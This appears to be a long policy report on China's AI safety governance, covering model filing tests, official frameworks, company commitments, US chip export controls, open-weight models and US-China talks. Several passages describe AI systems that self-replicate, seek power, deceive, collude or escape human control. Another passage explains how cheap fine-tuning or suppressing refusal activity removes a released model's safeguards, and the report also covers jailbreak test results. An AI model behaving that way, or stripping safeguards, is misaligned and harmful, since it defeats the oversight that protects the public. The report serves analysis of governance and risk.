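| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, damage to the national image |
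| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, religion, sex, age or health |
| Commercial wrongs | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaks of trade secrets |
| Violations of individual rights | 7 | Breaches of privacy, defamation, harm to health |
| Unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | Wrong medical advice |

Under the 2024 document, a provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. It draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers have to be acceptable.

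The provider also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and at most 5 percent of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a provider can't pass by making its model refuse every question about politics.

Reviewers also test the training data. They read a random sample of at least 4,000 items, and at least 96 percent must be free of illegal or harmful content. A provider should not use a source if more than 5 percent of its material contains such content.

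A question about building a bomb could fall under terrorism or violence, but the standard does not require testing whether a model could guide a novice through growing a pathogen, break into a company's network without help or copy itself to another server. Under the 2024 document, providers were supposed to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that deceive people, copy or modify themselves, or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these risks.

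### Could Beijing turn the filing system to extreme risk?

Chinese regulators already have the legal power to stop a launch, which neither Britain nor the US federal government has. The CAC and the standards committee could add questions about weapons and hacking without waiting for the legislature. Providers already expect to test models before launch, and officials can already try the models themselves. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, also calls for stronger risk assessment of AI, which gives regulators a firmer legal basis for asking these questions.

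Since November 2025, China has also required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious network incidents within an hour, and most other network operators to do so within four hours. If an AI agent attacked a hospital, the hospital would have to report it, so officials would hear about the attack quickly. But the rules are about networks, so the agent's developer might not have to report anything.

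The tests would need a complete redesign. A 90 percent pass mark lets a model fail 100 questions out of 1,000. That may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, but even one working recipe for a nerve agent would be unacceptable. Question-and-answer tests also reveal little about what a model does when it can use a computer for hours, which is why Britain's AISI built its cyber ranges. Developers would have to give officials much deeper access than a test account, and the officials would have to include biologists and hackers as well as people who know the Party's political positions.

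*人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, acknowledges that AI has become harder to test and that traditional management mechanisms fit it poorly. According to the Asia Society briefing, Beijing has no body clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risk. Some Chinese institutes can test models, but they do not seem to have links to the security services that would let them test under classified conditions.

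The filing requirement also applies late and leaves out some important uses. The 2023 measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a developer could use a powerful model for its own research, or publish the weights for users abroad, without clearly triggering the requirement. Europe's AI Act has a similar gap for tests inside a laboratory, but it covers open-weight models offered in the EU.

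The April 2026 guideline on ethics reviews could catch some projects earlier. It tells organisations that develop AI to set up ethics committees and links their reviews to the algorithm filing. High-risk work, such as systems that make autonomous decisions where safety is at stake, must go to a panel of experts convened by government departments. This is probably a better starting point for extreme risk than the 31-item list, because experts can ask about dangers that no test question covers. But the guideline's other examples of high-risk work, systems that influence public opinion or human emotions, are again everyday concerns.

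Beijing could add a check on frontier models to its existing filing system faster than most governments could create one from nothing. The hard part would be testing the models, and China is not ahead of other governments in that.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the official document that deals with extreme risk. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued the first version in September 2024. It published version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency centre, under the CAC's guidance. The Asia Society briefing calls it the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks.

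Version 2.0 sorts risks into flaws in the technology, dangers in how people use it, and wider effects on society. Much of it covers familiar problems such as bias, data leaks and job losses, but three passages relate to extreme risk.

*Weapons.* Models are trained on very broad data and can retrieve more information, so they could give extremists the knowledge to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Existing controls on that knowledge might then fail.

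The framework describes a loss of control in which, after a sudden and unexpected leap in capability, an AI system might gather resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The first version already contained much of this, including the possibility that AI becomes self-aware, which few Western government documents mention.

When a developer releases a model's weights, the model's flaws spread to everything others build on it, and criminals can more easily turn it into a harmful tool. The authors still support open-source development.

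Version 2.0 adds a principle that people should be able to trust AI applications and prevent loss of control. It recommends that humans keep the final decision at critical points and that operators be able to cut off a system in an emergency. It also proposes grading risks by where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it is used. A modest model running a power grid could then rank as riskier than a more capable one that writes poems, whereas a compute threshold would wrongly treat the poetry model as the greater risk.

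The Chinese framework covers dangers similar to those in the EU's Code of Practice. But it does not require companies to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities or run tests, and it has no deadlines or penalties.

But TC260 can turn guidance into a national standard, as it did in about 14 months with the technical document behind the filing system. If it did the same for the extreme risks in version 2.0 of the framework, officials could begin to ask about them in filings. A more detailed standard on biological risk, for example, would therefore matter more than a third version of the framework.

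### Red lines and yellow lines

The most specific Chinese work on thresholds is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that also trains its own models, and Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and connects Chinese and foreign experts. They offered the framework to other developers as a template. It covers deliberate misuse, loss of control, accidents and wider systemic harm.

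It resembles the safety frameworks of American companies, but has two kinds of threshold. A *red line* marks a risk that nobody should accept. A *yellow line* comes earlier and serves as a warning. The two lines create three zones:

- In the green zone, the developer can release the model with routine safeguards.
- In the yellow zone, it needs stronger safeguards and should control who gets access.
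- In the red zone, it should stop development or deployment until it has brought the risk down.

To decide whether a model has crossed a line, the developer considers its test scores, where people will use it, who might want to abuse it and which capability would make the harm possible. The same ability to plan laboratory work might be acceptable in a supervised research tool but unacceptable in a model that anyone can download.

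The laboratory then applied the framework to recent American and Chinese models in a technical report. It tested them for seven dangers: hacking, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, AI that conducts AI research without control, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most also belonged there for biological and chemical risks.

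The hacking result is already out of date. It covers models from mid-2025, and by the summer of 2026 Kimi K3 could complete a whole simulated attack on a corporate network in at least one of ten attempts. The biology result matters more as a precedent, because a state-backed Chinese laboratory reported that it could not show that the models were safe, the same kind of finding that led American companies to add safeguards in 2025.

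A weakness of the framework is that it binds only the laboratory, even though the laboratory can apply it to any developer's model. If the laboratory placed an Alibaba or DeepSeek model in the yellow zone, the framework would not require the company to change anything.

### What Chinese companies promise, test and publish

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), signed AI Safety Commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body close to the government. The companies promised to set up teams to manage risk, to have testers attack their models before release, to protect their data and infrastructure, to be more open about what their models can do, and to support research on frontier safety.

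Most of this would fit easily into an American company's policy. The largest omission is a promise to define a level of danger at which the company would hold a model back. Zhipu had made that promise separately in May 2024, when it signed international commitments at a summit in Seoul, but nobody is responsible for enforcing either document.

The companies have published little to show how they keep these promises. Concordia AI found in 2025 that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published results of safety evaluations in their technical reports. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight companies on safety. Of the three Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D and Alibaba a D minus, and none had published a safety framework. The American companies Meta and xAI also got a D, while Anthropic and OpenAI got the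 highest grade, a C plus.

A company may test more than it publishes. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported, citing one unnamed source, that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for dangers such as self-replication and hacking. The company did not release the results. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer that publishes no results has run any tests. A government may be able to, but no Chinese rule clearly requires developers to hand over such results.

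DeepSeek did publish a safety evaluation that month, with a paper on its R1 model in the journal *Nature*. The company rated the model's safety as moderate without its external filters, comparable to an OpenAI model from May 2024, and as considerably better with them. The better rating does not apply to downloaded copies, because DeepSeek gives away the model's weights without the filters.

CAISI downloaded a later version of R1 and found that, under a common jailbreaking technique, it complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the same test. CAISI has a mandate to promote American AI, so its comparisons call for some caution, but the gap is too large for framing to explain. The result also shows a limit of the filing system, since officials approve a service with its filters on, but people can download the weights and run the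 model without those filters.

Some Chinese developers are meanwhile moving towards the kind of AI that most worries safety researchers. According to the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". He has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AI that matches humans, but not yet in AI that far exceeds them. If he is right, this helps explain their thin safety reports, because a company that expects AI only to match humans has less reason to study loss of control.

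### CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the safety institutes

China's counterpart to the British and American AI testing bodies is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris. It is a network of existing institutions rather than a government agency or a laboratory. Its members include Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT and a think tank linked to the industry ministry.

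CnAISDA does not test models itself, although several of its members do. The Asia Society briefing finds that CnAISDA has good relations with the leading Chinese developers, but that its members work less closely with them than CAISI's testers do with American companies. Like AISI and CAISI, CnAISDA cannot require a company to hand over a model.

Its influence comes largely from the people behind it. They include Andrew Yao, who has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chairs the national expert committee on AI governance. They can discuss technical matters with foreign scientists and tell senior officials in Beijing what they have heard.

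The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, sees CnAISDA as evidence that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty. The idea does seem to have spread this way, but its implementation changed considerably. Britain created a public laboratory and then looked for ways to use its findings, while China started by connecting its experts and left testing to the organisations already doing it.

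Because the network is loose, it can include people with different views and contacts, and foreigners can meet its members without entering formal talks with the Chinese state. But its looseness also makes joint testing difficult. A foreign government that wanted to compare results on biological risk would have to choose a member institution, and might choose one that the United States has sanctioned. In 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to it. The Asia Society briefing expresses hope that official talks will push China to concentrate its testing in a smaller group of institutions with more authority.

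### How the official language changed

The Party leadership put AI safety on its domestic agenda in July 2024 at the Third Plenum, a Central Committee meeting that set the direction of reform for the following years. The plenum's decision called for a system to supervise AI safety. The call appears in a passage on public safety, alongside biosecurity and cybersecurity, which suggests that the leaders were concerned with more than online speech. The decision did not describe the system or specify any dangers.

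In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He asked for faster work on laws and regulations, and for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

In January 2026 People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (彭 and 曾, 2026), a conversation about why the world is paying attention to superintelligence. One of the two speakers was Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

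On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, quotes him saying that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He proposed much the same remedies as in April 2025, but speaking of loss of control is more direct than asking for AI to be "controllable".

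The same day, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), published a plan for international cooperation on AI, which is reproduced in 第一财经's *事关人工智能，国家发展改革委，最新发布* (2026). The plan's safety section proposes sharing information about cyber threats and preventing misuse. It does not mention loss of control, although the plan's ethical principles include keeping AI controllable. The agencies that carry out policy had evidently not gone as far as Xi did in his speech.

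The strongest language appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), signed Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It says that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. It calls on governments to draw red lines that nobody may cross and to keep AI under human control at all times.

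According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. The clauses after "intelligence explosion" describe AI with goals of its own and a threat to survival, which leaves little doubt about the danger the author has in mind, although some Chinese readers take the Chinese phrase more loosely, as a burst of progress.

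An essay in *Qiushi* isn't a policy decision, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. The journal probably published the passage deliberately, because its website ran it again eleven days later in 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter piece about only the challenges. Party officials read the journal to learn which ideas are acceptable, so an official who wants to raise the subject of human extinction can now cite the essay.

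But the warning is one sentence in a long essay, which gives much more space to the gap between rich and poor countries and to slow, fragmented international rule-making. The essay does not call for slower AI development.

### Plans for an AI law

China still has no national law devoted to AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft AI law on its work plans for 2023 and 2024. The 2025 plan replaced it with vaguer wording about legislation for the healthy development of AI.

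Comprehensive AI legislation returned to the agenda in 2026. On 11 May the State Council promised to speed it up, but the national legislature's plan, published the same day, was more cautious. The plan directed the relevant bodies to do research and drafting, and made deliberation dependent on circumstances, according to *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (李, 2026), an interview with two legal scholars.

The NDRC then repeated the promise twice. On 31 July its spokesman said it would speed up the AI law, and also celebrated more than ten billion downloads of Chinese models (钛媒体's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of its innovation department, promised to accelerate a "basic and comprehensive" law and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems (财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026).

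"Whole life cycle" is the most interesting part of this for extreme risk. The filing system starts when a company wants to launch a public service, but standards for the whole life cycle could also cover training and the use of models inside a company, where OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents began. Wang also wants developers and operators to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Phoenix's AI research institute. She offered them transition periods and *regulatory sandboxes*, in which companies can test new products under looser rules and official supervision.

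There is no timetable for the law, and the earlier plans are a reason for caution. The NDRC can promise to speed up a law, but the legislature has to pass it. The NDRC is also mainly an economic planner. Both 2026 work plans use the phrase "healthy development" for AI, and Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, one of the scholars in the interview, says the law should give innovation a prominent place.

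Zhi also proposes raising algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment from departmental rules to a higher legal level within three to five years. This could give regulators more authority and allow heavier penalties, but it would do little about extreme risk if the assessment still consisted of the same 31 items. He prefers to write narrower rules first and delay a general law until officials understand AI better. That approach has worked fairly well for labelling and recommendation algorithms, where regulators could respond to problems as they appeared, but it is less suited to a danger that must be prevented from happening even once.

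### Sincere concern or diplomatic positioning?

Chinese leaders may speak about extreme risk because they are worried, or because it helps China's position abroad. There is evidence for both.

Scientists with a record of concern about extreme risk are close to policy in China, which suggests that concern there is sincere. Yao, Xue and the Tsinghua computer scientist Zhang Yaqin were among 25 experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. The paper, published in *Science* in May 2024, warned of large-scale social harms and malicious use. Tsinghua's school of public policy advertised it in *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (清华大学公共管理学院, 2024), with a full Chinese translation. Two of the three Tsinghua scientists then helped to set up CnAISDA.

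Some of the official evidence also has a domestic audience. The Third Plenum's decision is an instruction to China's own bureaucracy, and *Qiushi* is written mainly for Party members. If the government only wanted to impress foreigners, it could have saved such language for summits. China's leaders also have good reason of their own to fear a technology that might escape everyone's control, because the Party puts so much effort into controlling information and organisations.

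The same *Qiushi* essay offers some evidence for positioning. It accuses "individual countries", plainly the United States, of using AI as a tool, cutting supply chains with export controls and forming exclusive clubs. It presents the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded in Shanghai, as an answer to the needs of poorer countries. If AI threatens everyone, Beijing can more easily argue that no country should withhold chips or write the rules without China.

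An article on the website of Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies, openly describes this competition, calling the assessment of AI risk "strategic gamesmanship" because no one can prove which danger is greatest. In its account, American talk of existential risk puts Silicon Valley at the centre, Europe's talk of ethics suits its regulators, and China calls safety a global public good so that a few countries cannot monopolise it. This is a scholar's analysis, not a government admission, and it applies just as well to Washington and Brussels as to Beijing.

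Beijing has been inconsistent too. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that in September, after American AI leaders called for a slowdown, China rejected what it saw as "fearmongering". It argues that Beijing worries more that people will use AI to tear society apart. Two months later, the Party's own journal published material on human survival. At the NDRC's November press conference, Wang called AI safety a problem no country could solve alone, but also advertised the help that Chinese models had given in an international security incident (东方财富网's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对 共研安全治理标准* (2026)).

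The two readings can both be true, since different people write these texts and a real fear can also be useful in diplomacy. The evidence of concern is strongest among scientists and weakest in the rules that companies have to obey, though the concern has clearly reached the Party's top leaders. It could still be sincere without strict rules, because American and British leaders also give warnings that go well beyond their binding law, and Chinese officials may fear that strict tests would slow their companies while they are still trying to catch up.

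In a *Qiushi* essay, Qing Yuan recommends that countries build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This may be realistic, given how little Beijing and Washington trust each other, but it would delay cooperation on the danger that Qing Yuan calls a possible threat to human survival. China could add tests for weapons and loss of control to its own filing standard without waiting for that trust. Such tests would require time and money from Chinese developers, so adding them would be better evidence of concern than publishing more essays.

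## US chip export controls and Chinese open-weight models

American officials can restrict the chips that Chinese laboratories train on, though they cannot inspect the laboratories themselves. The Chinese government sees those restrictions as an attempt to hold China back. Many people in Washington see a danger in capable Chinese models that anyone can download, and accuse some of the companies that make them of copying American models.

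### How the chip controls work

Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. The requirement depends mainly on a chip's *total processing performance* (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The main threshold has been 4,800 since late 2023. Nvidia's H200, a chip from 2024, has a TPP of about 15,800.

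*More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* explains that the 2023 revision extended the licence requirement to sales anywhere in the world if the buyer is headquartered in a country such as China. The rules also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, including those that TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan. Companies on the Entity List need a licence for any American goods, software or technology, and officials will probably refuse it. Separate controls on lithography machines, which print the circuits, keep Chinese factories from making the densest chips.

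### Buying time or containing China

Some people defend the controls as a way to gain time for safety. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of American technology controls, sets out the argument. If AI that builds its own successors is dangerous enough to need limits on how fast it is developed, as Amodei believes, the United States can risk slowing down only if China slows down too. Chip controls would slow China without its consent.

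In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the current lead in months is the wrong thing to measure, and ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. They distinguish what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States, for instance through smuggled chips, espionage or training on American models' answers. In their view, a developer that depends on American models can catch up but will find it harder to overtake, so the more Chinese progress depends on American sources that Washington can cut off, the safer it would be for American companies to slow down.

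This argument only works if the companies spend the extra time on safety, and no federal law requires them to. The administration mostly defends the controls as a way to stay ahead of China. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent considers the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks.

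Beijing rejects the safety argument. In November, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries and called the latest restrictions "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Some poorer countries share the suspicion. Pakistan told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology" (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

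Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, raised an American objection too, arguing that tighter controls would push China to make its own chips sooner and that the United States would gain more by keeping China dependent on American chips. Nvidia stood to earn billions from selling chips to China, but the argument should still be judged on its merits.

### The H200 decision

Trump loosened the controls before he tightened them. In December 2025, after a summit with Xi, he said he would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below a set limit.

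The exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay chip deliveries to American customers. It can ship China at most half as many chips as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory tests samples from every shipment, and the buyer must prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips. Washington also collects a 25 percent tariff when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan on their way to China. These conditions address supply, diversion and military use, but they do not require the buyer to test its models for dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the controls are not mainly a safety policy.

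Sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China started slowly. BIS had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy them by May, but in July its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the 100,000 chips Washington allowed each to buy. Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland to protect demand for Chinese chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

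In November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of H200-family chips to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them, and did not explain why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. If the $2.4 billion included all of those chips, they would have sold for at most $4,000 each, a fraction of the normal price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold or the 600,000 estimate is too high.

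Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip". He pointed out that the Commerce Department had not added any Chinese companies to its control list since October. Reuters had reported that the department was holding off on listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid angering Beijing.

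### The November rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. Controls on shipping chips to China did not stop this, because a developer in Beijing who logs in to a server in Malaysia imports nothing. One supplier was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and Bessent criticised the Commerce Department for acting too late, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

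A new rule followed on 16 November and took effect three days later. It came out under BIS's name, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main provisions:

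- A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that work as one linked system count together.
- Data centres that already serve such companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.
- Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt.

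Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H200 chips, which would take roughly a year to reach the EU's compute threshold. A Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips in each of several unconnected data centres. It could then serve many customers, but could hardly train a frontier model, which takes tens of thousands of closely connected chips.

The rule probably won't stop Chinese models from running on American chips. A Malaysian company that downloads an Alibaba model and runs it for Malaysian customers is not providing computing power to a Chinese firm. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that these data centers help Chinese models spread.

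### How much the controls slow Chinese developers

The controls have clearly limited China's supply of chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's flagship chip is about one-seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, partly because China cannot buy the best lithography machines.

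Chinese developers have more computing power than these figures suggest, because they also use imported, rented and smuggled chips. The Hoover Institution's *America and China* estimates that the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China overall, but that its models are only six to nine months ahead.

Four years of controls have not obviously lengthened that lead. Epoch AI estimated that it averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025, and measurements from 2026 are similar. One explanation is that Chinese laboratories have become more efficient. In Osmonbekov (2026), *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, the analyst Brendan Burke says they have made *attention*, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to the others, about ten times less complex to calculate. He thinks they found the method because they were short of chips. Still, Chinese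 developers might have caught up if they had had more chips, so the steady gap doesn't prove that the controls failed.

The November rule could have a larger effect. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai may have to postpone GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, until 2027. Meanwhile, it has released GLM-5.4, which is a quarter of that size but, it says, performs as well as models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, better design can make up for a good part of the missing chips.

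Rhodium compares the computing power installed in the United States with what Chinese firms can use anywhere. It estimates that strict enforcement, including an end to H200 licences, would widen the gap in 2027 from six times to twelve. What happens after that depends on China's own chip production:

| American policy | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
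|---|---|---|
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |
| Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |

If Huang is right that strict controls make Chinese production take off, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as under the looser policy with slow growth. The United States would have gained only a few years of a larger lead. For someone who expects the most dangerous period to come before 2030, those years may be reason enough for the controls.

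### Why nobody can recall a released model

Once a company publishes a model's weights, people can copy them to machines the company can't access. Later versions may be safer, but users don't have to install them.

Users can leave out the filters, as with DeepSeek's R1, and they can also remove the safeguards in the model itself. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is part of its weights, but developers usually add it late in training, and a little more training can undo it. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues did this to Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. Another method is to find the activity inside the model that accompanies refusals and suppress it.

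A more durable safeguard is to leave dangerous material, such as detailed virology, out of the training data. This is harder for hacking, because the skills overlap so much with ordinary programming.

### The case for open weights

Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when his staff tried to use closed American models against the attack by OpenAI's models, the safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. According to Cain (2026), in *China has subverted the AI race*, they ran that model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines to work out what had happened. Delangue argues more broadly that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries is a bigger risk than powerful AI itself.

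His company depends on open models, just as OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling closed ones, but his example shows that safeguards can hurt defenders. A closed developer could solve part of the problem by giving vetted security teams a less restricted version, but a small firm under attack can't wait for vetting and may not want to send its confidential logs to another company.

The argument is weaker for biological weapons because a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, while a defender can sometimes fix a software flaw within days of finding it. The worry about concentrated power applies to both cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it does not require companies to publish every model. They could hold back the few with the most dangerous capabilities and release the rest.

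### How the rules treat open weights

None of the three jurisdictions has a general ban on publishing the weights of a dangerous model. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls only on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). The Trump administration soon said it would not enforce them, and the November rule formally removed them. The US government can still act against a closed model. Cain reports that an export-control order suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from June until 1 July 2026.

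China supports open release, although Framework 2.0 warns of its dangers. The EU regulates open release most strictly, because developers of open models with systemic risk must assess the danger before release.

### The dispute over distillation

*Distillation* means training one model on the answers of a more capable one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. A developer can send that model a huge number of questions and train on the answers, which costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch.

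On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of buying bulk subscriptions to American models to extract their capabilities. The agencies said the companies had taken "capabilities worth billions" since 2024, and that this had let DeepSeek understate its training costs. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to self-reliance.

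The delay to GLM-5.5 gives the American side some support. One of the Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation, which would hardly matter to a company that did not distill American models. But distillation and China's real gains in efficiency can both explain the narrow gap. The main safety concern is that a copied model may gain an ability without the original's safeguards, because its developer chooses which answers to train on.

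### Do the controls rule out cooperation on safety?

In the autumn of 2026, Beijing agreed to discuss AI safety with Washington even though the US was restricting its computing power. About two weeks after the distillation accusations, the two countries held their first dialogue on AI under their current leaders, and Bessent proposed that they notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week, but the talks went ahead without them.

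The talks and the restrictions overlapped even more closely in November. Trump left for Asia on the day the rule on rented chips came out. The next day China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). On 19 November, the day the rule took effect, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed, by Bessent's account, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting. Bessent was a leading figure in both the talks and the restrictions, since his department had helped write the rule.

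Beijing sometimes breaks off security talks over other disputes. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. But it kept talking about AI, which suggests that it wanted these talks, or at least the trade truce around them, more than it wanted to punish Washington for the rule.

However, neither a notification channel nor a statement about military decisions requires much trust. An agreement to slow AI development would be much harder, because each side would need to know how much computing power the other had. US export controls give Chinese companies a reason to hide how much they have. But the controls also lead sellers and data centres to keep better records of who uses advanced chips, and inspectors could one day use them.

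Washington could also offer to relax the controls in return for commitments it can check. Beijing has let in few H200s, so it would probably ask for newer chips or chipmaking machines, which Washington least wants to sell.

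## Official talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials have held two series of talks on AI risk. The first, under President Biden, lasted from May to November 2024 and produced one sentence about nuclear weapons. The second began in May 2026, after several years of unofficial meetings among scientists and former officials. It has produced a dialogue, a plan for an incident channel and, according to the United States, an understanding about military decisions.

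### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Relations were only just recovering, and that spring the two countries had had almost no active channels below the most senior officials. Pacific Forum (2024), a research institute in Honolulu, counted more than 20 dialogue frameworks between them by late 2024.

American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department's technology office led the American side, while China sent officials from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to the Asia Society Center for China Analysis. Neither government put its arms control officials in charge. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI and raised China's misuse of the technology. The Chinese objected to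 American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for global rules. Each side published its own account, and neither announced an agreement or a date for a second meeting.

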